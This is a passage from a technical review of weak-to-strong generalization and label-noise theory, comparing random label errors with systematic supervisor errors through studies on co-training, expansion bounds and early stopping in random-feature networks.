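At the same 20% error rate, errors confined to the partner reduced performance more than twice as much as random errors. Khan and Misri estimate that training on the full set with random errors was equivalent to training on about 1,100 clean examples, compared with about 455 for partner errors. These figures come from one training run each. A simple classifier based on word and character counts, trained on the same labels, also did worse with partner errors, losing 10.1 points compared with 6.9 for random errors.

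Noise that a student can average out probably doesn't explain all the harm from the partner errors. With a fifth of the labels moved to one partner, each question becomes roughly a two-way choice, for which the squared rule from earlier gives about 1,010 clean examples. Ambiguous messages may explain some of the rest. Suppose a message has a 55% chance of belonging to option A and a 45% chance of belonging to B. If A's errors all go to B and B's go to a third option, the label is A with probability $0.55 \times 0.8 = 0.44$ and B with probability $0.45 \times 0.8 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.47$. The student learns the wrong answer, and more data won't change that. If the errors are spread evenly over all the wrong options, A remains the most likely label.

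Khan and Misri didn't test partners chosen at random, so they can't separate the effect of sending all errors to one option from the effect of that option being easy to confuse with the correct one. They also used the test examples to choose the partners, which could exaggerate the damage.

Neither kind of injected error is a real labeller's mistake, but the partner errors seem somewhat closer. When Khan and Misri had an LLM from another family label the test examples, it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. Of its 33 disagreements on questions with named options, 16 went to the partner, or 48%, against the 27% expected by chance. (For this count, they left each example out when choosing its partner.)

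### A model trained on its own sums

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, compared a model's own errors with random ones. Their 14-million-parameter transformer learns to add numbers written with the last digit first. It first trains on correct answers for short numbers. It then answers slightly longer problems, trains on its own answers, and moves on to problems one digit longer. The supervisor in each round is the student's previous version.

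In the test of random errors, the model learned from correct answers for numbers of up to 10 digits and then from its own answers for 11 to 18 digits. For the 19-digit problems, Lee and colleagues took correct answers and replaced a share of them with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well when 80% of the 19-digit answers were random. The training data for shorter numbers was unchanged, so the random share of all the answers was far below 80%.

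They then trained the model on its own 19-digit answers, using the same number of examples and training steps. It did worse than when it was trained on answers of similar accuracy whose errors were random replacements, even though its own answers had far fewer wrong digits. They counted an answer as wrong if any digit was wrong. A random replacement gets about nine digits in ten wrong, while the errors in the model's own answers tended to come only near the end, where it dropped a digit or was off by one.

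A possible explanation is that a transformer writes a number one digit at a time, with each digit depending on those before it. With 80% random answers, the correct first digit appears 28% of the time and every other digit 8% of the time, so the correct one is still the most common. Random answers rarely start with several correct digits. Among training answers whose first two digits are correct, $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01)$, or about 96%, are genuine, so their next digit is also correct. The model therefore learns to continue correctly. If an answer goes wrong only at the seventeenth digit, its earlier digits don't distinguish it from a correct answer. If most answers of that kind go wrong in the same way, the wrong continuation becomes the most common one.

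Lee and colleagues also injected artificial versions of these mistakes. They changed some of the last three digits by one, deleted up to three of them, or did both. These artificial mistakes did more harm than random replacement. The model tolerated more of every kind of error after 20 rounds of training on its own answers than after five.

Lee and colleagues trained ten models on numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained each one further on its own answers to between 10,000 and a million 11-digit problems. They kept the total number of 11-digit examples seen in training the same, so smaller sets were repeated more often. Models that started below 98% accuracy on 11 digits did worse with larger sets, whereas larger sets should have helped if the errors had been random.

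Wen and colleagues found in a matched comparison that random errors did more harm than the model's own errors, but each prompt held only about 160 examples. Lee and colleagues typically added 50,000 examples per round, which is enough for random errors to average out.

### When some correct labels are available

*Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) found no such disadvantage for a network's errors. It studied how quickly the error of learners with a few correct labels and many weak ones falls as the number of correct labels $n$ grows. If the error is roughly $C/n^{\gamma}$, a larger $\gamma$ means faster learning.

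One experiment used CIFAR-10 with two kinds of weak label. The first came from a separate network trained to 90% accuracy. The second was made by keeping each correct label with probability 0.9 and otherwise drawing a label at random from all ten classes. Because the draw could return the original label, about 91% of these labels were correct. The number of weak labels grew with the square of $n$.

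| Weak labels | $\gamma$ without weak labels | $\gamma$ with weak labels | Fall in error when $n$ doubles, with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a 90%-accurate network | 0.46 | 0.97 | 49% |
| Randomly corrupted | 0.45 | 0.81 | 43% |

Without weak labels, doubling $n$ cut the error by only about 27%. Both kinds of weak label therefore sped up learning a great deal, and the network's labels did so at least as much as the random ones.

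In an ordinary weak-to-strong test, the weak labels determine the student's answers. Robinson and colleagues instead used weak labels to learn features, and correct labels to train the network that gave the final answers. They first trained a network on the weak labels and froze it, keeping only its features. They then trained a smaller network on the correct labels. It used those features along with others it learned directly from the images.

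A regular error does less harm under this arrangement, because a model can learn the pattern from a few correct labels and correct for it. Random flips have no such pattern. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, all 300 errors fall among the 400 reviews with negations, and the student gets all 400 wrong. A second model could instead receive the weak supervisor's verdict as a feature, along with whether the review contains a negation. From a small number of correct labels, it could learn that the verdict is usually wrong when there is a negation. By reversing the verdict in those cases, it would get 300 of the 400 right, and its overall accuracy would be 90%, compared with the supervisor's 70%.

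Predictable errors can even be an advantage. Robinson and colleagues assume in their theory that some set of features predicts the weak labels exactly, and they add an error term for cases where none does. Labels from a fixed network meet this assumption if the learner can represent that network, but randomly corrupted labels can't, because no feature of an image predicts a random draw.

The two values of $\gamma$ don't show that the network's labels were better overall, because a steeper curve can still lie above a flatter one at a given $n$. Only about 10% of the labels were wrong, so the kind of error could have only a small effect. Robinson and colleagues also didn't compare students trained on the weak labels alone, where one would expect the usual gap.

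Lee and colleagues' model also had correct labels, two million of them in the main addition experiments, and its own errors still did more harm than random ones. But those labels covered only short numbers. For long numbers, the model trained directly on its wrong answers, with no correct labels to correct them against. This is closer to the problem of supervising superhuman models, where people can supply correct labels for easy tasks but perhaps not for hard ones.

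### Which differences recur

Across photographs, news text and arithmetic, errors that depended on the input usually did more harm than random errors at a similar rate. For photographs and news text, this was true even when the random errors followed the same class pattern. The extra harm from the class pattern itself was less consistent. It was large with 2,818 examples, disappeared in a larger dataset, and returned when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones.

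The gap between random and real errors depends heavily on the training method. On the worst-of-three labels for CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured a gap of 9.0 points with ordinary training but only 0.3 with DivideMix, a method built for noisy labels. With ELR, another such method, the network did 1.6 points better with human errors than with random ones.

Random errors can also do harm on their own. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a two-way sentiment task and fine-tuned three language models on the resulting noisy set. If we treat the original labels as correct, the noisy set was 60% accurate.

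| Student | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 40% flipped | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 75.5% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 57.7% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 85.1% | 0.74 |

The Qwen2 student was less accurate than its labels, even though every error in them was random. With 20% of the labels flipped, none of the three lost more than four points. Random flips therefore don't guarantee a high PGR, especially when the flip rate is close to one half.

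## The assumption that errors are independent of the input

Most proofs about learning from noisy labels assume class-conditional noise, where only the true class affects the chance of an error. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde y \mid x, y) = P(\tilde y \mid y).$$

Random flips are independent of the input because the experimenter flips labels without looking at the inputs. The loss corrections and flip-rate estimates described earlier depend on this independence.

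The assumption also makes it safe to discard wrongly labelled examples. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* that, under this assumption, the correctly labelled examples of a class cover the same range of inputs as the whole class. Suppose an experimenter could remove the 300 wrongly labelled film reviews. If the errors came from random flips, the other 700 would still include every sort of review. But if the word-counting model had labelled the reviews, none that says "not bad at all" would be left, so the student would never train on one.

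### No outside source of randomness

A fixed weak model violates this assumption. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when a weaker model or a set of rules supplies the labels, some inputs get the wrong label every time, and no outside random process corrupts the labels.

They conclude that this rules out Tsybakov noise as well as class-conditional noise. Tsybakov noise lets the randomness vary with the input but limits how many inputs have label probabilities close to one half, and it still treats the more likely label for each input as the correct one. With a fixed model, the more likely label is whatever the model outputs, so by that standard the word-counter never makes a mistake.

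Lang and colleagues are less certain about instance-dependent noise, calling it "arguably not appropriate" for a weak model. The general definition of this noise covers a fixed model's errors, but the useful theorems add conditions, such as the Massart bound, that these errors violate.

Some research on hand-written labelling rules reverses the class-conditional assumption. A 2016 paper by Ratner and colleagues, cited by Lang and colleagues, assumes that the true label is independent of the input given the weak label. If 70% of the reviews labelled "positive" really are positive, then the same 70% would have to hold for both the raves and the complaints with that label. The text of a review would give no clue that its label was wrong, so training a student would be pointless. Random flips violate this assumption, because the text of a rave still shows that it is positive after its label has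 been flipped to "negative".

A later bound by Fu and colleagues (2020) replaces the assumption with a penalty for violating it. Lang and colleagues calculate the penalty for a single rule with error rate $\alpha$ in both classes, when the input fully determines the true label. It is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or 0.84 at $\alpha=0.3$. When 30% of the labels are wrong, the bound therefore guarantees only that the student's error is below 84%.

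### A test on a million clothing photographs

If errors are random within each class, no model can predict them on new examples. This gives a way to test the assumption. Let $w_i$ be the share of examples in true class $i$, and let $T_{ij}$ again be the chance that an example of class $i$ gets label $j$. The best a model can do on class $i$ is to predict the likeliest label every time, so its agreement with held-out noisy labels is at most

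$$\sum_i w_i \max_j T_{ij}.$$

For film reviews with 30% random flips, the limit is 70%.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes with noisy labels. They trained an image network on half of the photographs and compared its predictions with the noisy labels on the other half. A subset of about 14,000 photographs with corrected labels let them estimate $w_i$ and $T_{ij}$. By that estimate, under class-conditional noise any network should disagree with at least 38.2% of the held-out labels. Theirs disagreed with only 16.1%. (The paper's text calls this figure an accuracy, but the calculation treats it as an error rate.)

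By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the error rate on $m$ examples is at least $\varepsilon$ below its expected value is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2212$ and half a million examples, this bound is about $10^{-21250}$.

This number overstates the certainty because it treats the estimated matrix as exact. But if the corrected photographs are a random sample, the sampling error in the 38.2% is only about 0.4 percentage points, far smaller than the 22-point gap. The result holds unless the corrected subset is very unrepresentative. It also agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that crowd workers' error rates varied between clusters of similar CIFAR images.

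The same limit applies to student–supervisor agreement. Burns and colleagues found that agreement on test examples was often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. With random flips, this could happen only through sampling error. Class-conditional noise allows slightly more agreement if one class is usually mislabeled. For example, with error rates of 5% and 55% in two equally common classes, the labels are 70% accurate and the limit is 75%. Agreement below the limit doesn't show that errors are independent of the input, since the student may have failed to learn predictable errors.

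### Two views of the same example

A fixed supervisor's errors can still look random to a student that can't see what caused them. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, built a learning method on this idea. They describe each example by two "views", $x_1$ and $x_2$, either of which is enough to determine the class. For a web page, $x_1$ might be the words on the page and $x_2$ the words in links that point to it. Their key assumption is that the views are independent within each class:

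$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y).$$

Suppose the supervisor is a fixed function $h$ of $x_1$, and the student uses only $x_2$. Since $x_2$ provides no information about $x_1$ beyond the class, it provides none about $h(x_1)$ either:

$$P(h(x_1) = \tilde y \mid x_2, y) = P(h(x_1) = \tilde y \mid y).$$

This is class-conditional noise with $x_2$ as the input. The supervisor is still deterministic, and the randomness comes from $x_1$, which varies among examples that the student cannot distinguish.

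In the film example, suppose the supervisor reads only headlines and the student reads only the text below them. The supervisor mistakes "A masterpiece of tedium" for praise. If headlines and texts are independent within each class, that headline is equally likely to appear above any negative review. The wrong labels then fall randomly among the negative texts, so the student can average them out.

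The supervisor can be very poor. Blum and Mitchell mention a rule that accepts a page as a course home page if it contains the word "handouts". In their data, 22% of pages were course home pages. If "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and 66% of those are course home pages, the rule misses 70% of course home pages and wrongly accepts about 4% of other pages. The two error rates add up to 0.74, which is below 1, so the labels still carry enough information.

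When the error rates differ between classes in this way, Blum and Mitchell make them equal by adding more noise. If the learner changes about 40% of the negative labels to positive at random, both rates become 42%, and the standard guarantees for random flips apply. They prove that any set of rules that can be learned from randomly flipped labels can also be learned from unlabelled examples and one weak rule of this kind. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses the same reduction without requiring either view to determine the class completely.

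Their experiment used 1,051 web pages from four universities, of which 12 had labels in each run. One classifier used the words on the page and another the words in links. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The combined classifier's error fell from 11.1% with the 12 labels alone to 5.0%. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

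Blum and Mitchell assume that, within each class, the words on a page are independent of the words in links to it. They found this somewhat plausible at first, because different people write the page and the links, but they add that their theorem suggests otherwise. If the assumption holds, unlabelled pages alone are almost enough to identify the classes, because the only ways to sort the pages that give the same result from the page's words as from the links' words are the true one, its reverse, and putting every page in the same class. But real pages have other properties that show up in both. A physics course page, for example, tends to attract links that mention physics, so the page's words help predict the links' words even among course pages.

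In an ordinary weak-to-strong test, both models read the same text, so the two views must be the features that each model uses. These features are likely to be strongly related. For example, irony that misleads the small model is also present in the large model's input. If the two sets of features were identical, they could be independent within a class only if they contained no information beyond the class itself.

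The student only needs the correct label to remain the most common one among inputs that it treats alike, so errors don't have to be fully independent of the input. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) describes a weaker condition from the linguist Steven Abney, which limits how much more often groups of examples from the two views may coincide than by chance.

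### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

Independence would also solve a measurement problem. Let $\rho$ be the supervisor's error rate in both classes and $d$ the share of examples on which student and supervisor disagree. If their errors are independent, the earlier formula for disagreement with randomly flipped labels applies, and solving it for the student's error rate gives

$$r = \frac{d-\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

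Lang and colleagues give a version of this formula for each class and trace it to Blum and Mitchell. An experimenter who knew only how often the supervisor is wrong could use the formula to measure a student's accuracy, which would be useful for tasks that people can't check.

The formula fails when the student copies the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it 90% of the time, the formula gives an impossible error rate of $r = -0.5$. The result is more misleading if the student repeats half of the supervisor's errors and makes an equal number of new ones. The student is then wrong on 30% of examples, but it also disagrees with the supervisor on 30%, so the formula gives an error rate of zero.

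Li and Cai, who don't assume independence, prove that unlabelled data can't even show whether the student has improved on its supervisor. In their example, each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The supervisor outputs $2u+z+v$. The student can't represent $v$, so it learns $2u+z$. If the true answer is $\tfrac12 u+v$, the student is worse than the supervisor, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the true answer is $-\tfrac12 u-v$, the student is better, with 8.25 against 11.25. The inputs, the weak labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so it's impossible to tell which case holds without correct labels.

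### Learning hard features from easy ones

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, allow the student to see everything its supervisor sees. They divide each input into easy features, which both models can use, and hard features, which only the student can use:

$$x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}], \qquad f(x) = f([x_{\text{easy}}, 0]).$$

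The equation for the weak model $f$ means that changing an input's hard features never changes the label $f$ gives it. Shin and colleagues also assume that the weak model's error rate $\varepsilon_1$ on inputs with easy features is much lower than its error rate $\varepsilon_2$ on inputs without them.

The student learns hard features from examples that also contain easy ones. Take the review "A wonderful film, and I never once looked at my watch". The weak model labels it correctly because of "wonderful". From many such reviews, the student can learn that not looking at one's watch goes with positive labels. It can then correctly classify a review that says only "I never once looked at my watch", while the weak model can only guess. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both easy and hard features the overlap density.

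The student learns very little from examples with only hard features. In the simplest version of the model, their easy features are all zero, so the weak model gives them all the same output. The amount of useful data therefore depends on how many examples overlap. If 2,000 of 10,000 examples overlap, 10% of their labels are wrong, and the errors act like random flips, then under the squared rule from earlier they are equivalent to about 1,280 clean examples.

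The argument relies on random noise to meet that proviso. Shin and colleagues write that a student that can learn the hard pattern can also learn it from noisy labels, and they cite Natarajan and colleagues, whose guarantees are for class-conditional noise. On overlapping examples, however, the weak model's errors depend on the easy features. They look random to a student learning the hard features only if easy and hard features are independent within each class, which is the same assumption Blum and Mitchell make. Suppose reviewers who write "wonderful" sarcastically also tend to complain about looking at their watch. The weak model might then label most reviews with that complaint "positive", and the student would learn to treat the complaint as praise.

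The student can also see the easy features, so it could ignore the hard ones and copy the weak model exactly. The three assumptions do not prevent this. Shin and colleagues' theorem adds a condition, adapted from Lang and colleagues, on how wrongly labelled examples relate to correctly labelled neighbours.

To test the idea on language models, Shin and colleagues first had to find the overlapping examples. They assumed that examples on which the weak model had low confidence contained only hard features. Among the rest, they picked those with features most similar to the low-confidence group. They used the same pair of models as EleutherAI, with linear probes on the larger one as students. Across 19 datasets, the students generally became more accurate as the researchers raised the share of overlapping examples from 0 to 100%. Where overlapping examples were scarce or hard to detect, students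 could do worse than their supervisor.

Raising the overlapping share also removes the examples on which the weak model was least confident, so the remaining weak labels were probably more accurate. That alone would help the students, so the result doesn't establish that they learned hard features from the overlap.

Their synthetic experiment avoids this problem by keeping 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and adding overlapping ones five at a time. The student improved most on test examples with only hard features, as expected from the mechanism. But Shin and colleagues' theory uses a Gaussian model in which features are uncorrelated within each group of examples, and the synthetic data probably follow the same model. If so, the easy and hard features were independent within each class, and the experiment tested only the favourable case.

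Pretraining plays a larger role in the nonlinear model in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025). The student learns easy, task-specific features from its supervisor but uses its own broader pretraining to learn the hard ones.

### How far the two models' errors overlap

When correct answers are available, experimenters can directly measure whether two models' errors are independent. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor and the ceiling model were both wrong on 10.8% of questions. If their errors were independent, their error rates of 20.8% and 13.7% would make both wrong on only about 2.8% of questions.

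These are averages over 15 tasks, and both models do worse on harder tasks, which would produce some of the overlap, but not all of it, even if their errors were independent within each task. On a two-choice task, a supervisor that is no worse than guessing is wrong at most half of the time. With independent errors within each task, both models would be wrong on the same question at most about 6.9% of the time, which is half the ceiling model's error rate. Copying can't explain the rest of the overlap, because the ceiling models never trained on the supervisors' labels. Some questions are presumably hard for both models, and some may have wrong answer keys.

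Goel and colleagues measure similarity with the score $\kappa$, given earlier in its simplest form for hard answers. The full version uses the models' probabilities. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, their agreement on a question is

$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Agreement between two models on a question is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The score compares their average agreement with that of two unrelated models that give the correct option the same average probability as they do. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more than the unrelated models would. If a question has more than two options, two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

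Using probabilities makes the score sensitive to confidence. Two identical models that are 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time have a similarity of 1 if only their chosen answers are compared, but about 0.14 if their probabilities are used. A low score can therefore mean that the models are unsure, even if they favour the same wrong answers. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so this probably doesn't explain their main result.

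The correlation reported earlier between similarity before training and the student's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. Similarity alone therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in improvement (0.85²), but only about 12% of the variation that remains after controlling for the accuracy gap (0.35²).

The negative correlation fits the theory, since a student should correct its supervisor's mistakes more easily when its own mistakes are different. But tasks differ in many other ways. Suppose a student does badly on one task before training because it hasn't learned the question format. Its answers will differ from the supervisor's, and almost any reasonable labels will improve it a lot. Several tasks like this would produce a strong negative correlation even if the overlap in errors had no effect. Controlling for the accuracy gap removes only some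 of this confounding.

Measuring improvement from the student's own initial accuracy adds to the problem. On average, students gained 7.4 points over their initial accuracy but finished only 3.3 points above their supervisors, so a correlation with PGR could look quite different. The 180 training runs also amount to fewer than 180 independent data points, because they all use the same 15 tasks, four supervisors and three students.

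A better comparison would keep the task and the student fixed and use several equally accurate supervisors that get different questions wrong. If the student gained more from the supervisors with less similar errors, differences between tasks couldn't be the reason.

Overlap can have this effect, at least in theory. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives the error of a student that is linear in its features. Part of that error comes from random noise in the supervisor's own training labels. Given enough weak labels, the student inherits less of this noise when its features overlap less with the supervisor's.

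## Assumptions that allow for model errors: correct neighbours and estimation noise

A student can correct its supervisor even when the supervisor's errors depend on the input. Some theories explain this by where the wrong labels lie among the correct ones. In others, part of the error comes from accidents of the supervisor's training, and a student can filter that part out.

### Neighbours with different labels

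The word-counting model labels the review that says "not bad at all" as "negative", but it would correctly label a paraphrase such as "really quite good". A student that treats the two reviews alike has to disagree with one of these weak labels. If the weak model labels most such paraphrases correctly, the student will disagree with the incorrect label. Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem, using three definitions.

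- The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(x)$ is the set of inputs that count as similar to $x$. It could contain all inputs with nearby features, or all fluent paraphrases of a text. The theorem allows any choice, as long as $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$ whenever $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$.
- A student is robust at $x$ if it gives $x$ and all its neighbours the same answer.
- Expansion concerns the examples of one true class. Let $G$ be those with correct weak labels and $B$ those with wrong ones. For a set $U$ of examples in $G$, let $\mathcal N(U)$ be all their neighbours. The class has $(c,q)$-expansion if every $U$ that contains more than a share $q$ of $G$ satisfies

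$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid B) > c\,P(U \mid G).$$

For example, if $c=0.8$ and $U$ contains half of the correctly labelled positive reviews, the neighbours of $U$ must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled positive reviews. The condition has to hold only for sets $U$ that some student of the given kind could get right.

Now let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong weak labels in the class, which must be below one half. Let $d$ be the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and $\nu$ the share on which it isn't robust. The theorem states that

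$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu + d + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right).$$

Without expansion or any robustness penalty, the right-hand side is $d+\alpha$. This bound is trivial, because a student that is wrong must either disagree with the weak label or repeat a wrong one. Expansion lowers the bound, because a robust student can't repeat all the wrong labels without also giving up many correct ones. The term with $\nu$ raises the bound when the student treats neighbours differently. The factor in front of $\nu$ grows with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 at $\alpha=0.3$ to 9 at $\alpha=0.45$.

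The $\tfrac32$ looks arbitrary, but it has a simple origin if there are two classes and the student is robust everywhere. Let $g$ be the share of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, and $b$ the share of wrongly labelled ones. The student disagrees with a weak label if it misses a correctly labelled example or corrects a wrongly labelled one, so

$$d = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha b, \qquad \text{student error} = (1-\alpha)(1-g)+\alpha(1-b) = d + \alpha(1-2b).$$

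The correctly labelled examples that the student gets right have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Robustness means the student gets those neighbours right too, so $b$ is at least $cg$ by expansion. The theorem also requires that $q$ is below $\tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$ and that the student disagrees with the weak label, or isn't robust, on at most a share $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the class. These conditions imply that $g$ is at least $\tfrac34$, so $b$ is at least $\tfrac34 c$, and substituting this gives the bound.

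The theorem's bound is loose. A student that got every example right would disagree with its supervisor's labels exactly where they are wrong, so $d=\alpha$. The bound then falls below $\alpha$ only if $c$ is above two thirds. Even at $c=1$, it guarantees only that this student makes at most half as many errors as its supervisor.

Full robustness is also a strong assumption, since most classifiers change their answer for some odd paraphrase. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a version in which a small share of each example's neighbours may get a different answer, but it requires expansion to hold even after a small share of the links between neighbours is removed. If a student gives a random neighbour a different answer 2% of the time, at most 10% of examples can have more than 20% of their neighbours treated differently. If we count that 10% as not robust, it still adds 15 percentage points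 to the bound at $\alpha=0.3$.

### Scattered errors and solid blocks of errors

Random flips and systematic errors behave differently under this definition, as the earlier example of 1,000 groups of 25 near-identical questions shows. Let two questions be neighbours if they belong to the same group, and let 30% of the labels be wrong.

If the errors are random flips and the groups are very large, about 30% of the labels in each group are wrong. Any collection of groups that contains half of the correct labels then also contains half of the wrong ones, so $c$ is close to 1. With only 25 labels in a group, some groups have few errors by luck. If we take the groups with the fewest errors until we have 30% of all correct labels, we get only about 16% of the wrong ones, which lowers $c$ to about 0.55. The theorem then does not guarantee a gain for an accurate student, but a majority vote in each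 group is still right about 98% of the time, so expansion, though sufficient for a gain, is not necessary.

If the errors instead fill 300 whole groups, no correctly labelled question has a wrongly labelled neighbour, so $c=0$ and the bound is the trivial $d+\alpha$. A student that copies every label has $d=0$ and an error of 30%, which equals the bound.

In the mixed case, half of the errors come from 150 groups that are wrong throughout, and the other half are scattered. If we ignore chance differences between groups, $c=0.5$. The student disagrees only with the scattered errors, so $d=0.15$, and the bound is $0.15+0.3\times0.25=0.225$. The student's real error is 0.15. Here the theorem does confirm a gain, even though half of the errors are systematic.

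Whether a real weak model's errors have correctly labelled neighbours depends on what counts as a neighbour. If neighbours are reviews with the same balance of pleasant and unpleasant words, the word-counter labels them all alike, so none of its errors has a correctly labelled neighbour in the same true class. If neighbours are paraphrases, many of its errors may have correctly labelled neighbours. An experimenter can't simply choose the neighbourhoods with the highest $c$, because the student has to be robust on them, and wider neighbourhoods usually raise $c$ but make robustness harder to achieve.

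Lang and colleagues give an example in which the same weak labels help one student and not another. The weak supervisor labels a review "positive" if it contains "incredible" and "negative" if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that classifies reviews by features of their meaning cannot copy the rule as easily.

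### A test with a two-word supervisor

Lang and colleagues ran this experiment on IMDb film reviews. Their rule went by whichever of the two words occurred more often, and gave no label in case of a tie, including when neither word appeared. The student was a linear classifier on frozen features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents texts by their meaning. The results for reviews that the rule labelled are:

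| | Truly negative reviews | Truly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem. On negative reviews, where expansion was high, the student's error rate was almost two thirds lower than the rule's. On positive reviews, the student did slightly worse than the rule. The bound was below the rule's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones, so it distinguished the case where the student improved on the rule from the case where it didn't.

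We can also use the equation for the student's error to estimate roughly what share of the wrong labels the student corrected. If we treat each column as a single run, the share is about 86% for negative reviews and 41% for positive ones.

A related theorem covers inputs without a weak label, provided they have both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours in suitable proportions. Blum and Mitchell's two independent views are a special case of this theorem, with $c=1$ and $q=0$, so expansion is a weaker assumption than independence. Again in the worst run, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the two-word rule left unlabelled.

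This is encouraging but thin evidence that real weak labels satisfy expansion. It comes from one dataset, and the two classes differed in more than expansion. The positive reviews had three times the share of wrong labels, which alone could explain the student's failure.

The measurement of $c$ is uncertain too. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained the student on many different samples and measured expansion for the sets that those students produced. They took the lowest value, but the search may have missed a worse set. To find neighbours, they had language models paraphrase the reviews. For a wrongly labelled review, a paraphrase model rewrote it without either keyword, and GPT-4 then reworded a sentence to include the correct keyword.

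Adding a keyword easily changes the label assigned by a rule based on two words. A fine-tuned language model uses the whole text, so a paraphrase seems less likely to change its label from wrong to correct. Expansion for such a model could be much lower than 0.85, and the IMDb test does not measure this.

### Errors that come from the supervisor's own training

Proofs that assume expansion attribute the student's gain to what it is unable or unlikely to learn. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that such proofs restrict the student so that it can't fit the supervisor's function, which leaves it unclear whether the student is stronger or just tends to learn different things. In their own model, the student is clearly stronger because it has the same kind of features as its supervisor but many more of them.

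Their explanation depends on the source of the supervisor's error. Part of any trained model's error is accidental, because it comes from the particular examples in the training set or, in some models, from the particular random features the model started with. This part changes if the model is retrained with a different draw of examples or features. Statisticians call error from a limited sample estimation error. Here, "estimation noise" means accidental error from either source.

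This noise is random only across retrainings of the weak supervisor, and the student learns from just one supervisor, so it can't average the noise out. But stopping the student's training early can filter out some of the noise if the student learns the directions that contain the truth faster than those that contain the noise.

Medvedev and colleagues use the same two-layer random-feature networks as Oliveira and Paquette, with a supervisor that has the best weights for its few units. If the student has unlimited width, then by training time $t$ it has learned a share

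$$1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

of the supervisor's function in direction $k$, where $\lambda_k$ is large for directions in which the student's features vary a lot.

How much can it gain by stopping early? Scale the true function $f^*$ so that its mean square is 1, and let $L$ be the supervisor's squared error. Because the supervisor has the best weights for its features, its remaining error is uncorrelated with its output. It follows that the supervisor's function is

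$$f = (1-L)\,f^* + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is uncorrelated with $f^*$ and has mean square $L(1-L)$. A student that removes all the noise and keeps the rest outputs $(1-L)f^*$, so its squared error is $L^2$.

Suppose $L=0.1$. The supervisor's function is then $0.9f^*$ plus noise with mean square 0.09. Let $\lambda=1$ in the direction of the truth and $\lambda=0.01$ in the directions that contain the noise. At $t=5$, the student has learned 99% of the supervisor's signal but only 5% of its noise, and its squared error is about 0.011. At $t=500$, it has also learned 99% of the noise, and its error rises to 0.099. PGR, computed from squared error with a perfect ceiling model, falls from 0.89 to 0.01 from longer training alone.

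Simulations show the same rise and fall. In ReLU networks with students of 16,384 units and supervisors of 16 to 256, the best student error was proportional to about the 1.85th power of the supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues derive an exponent of at least 1.49 for ReLU networks under an extra assumption. For linear networks, where they prove a square law, the measured exponent was 2.03. In both cases the students' advantage disappeared when they trained to convergence.

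In this setting, early stopping can't bring the student's error below $\tfrac34L^2$, whatever the stopping time. A chain of students, each learning from the last, can't get below $\tfrac14L^2$. If the supervisor has hardly learned the function and $L$ is close to 1, the student's squared error is also close to 1.

The limit applies to squared error, not to accuracy. If $L=0.9$, a student that filters out all the noise outputs $0.1f^*$ and has a squared error of 0.81. If $f^*$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, this student still classifies every input correctly. Random flips likewise shrink the student's outputs without changing their sign.

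### What regularisation can repair

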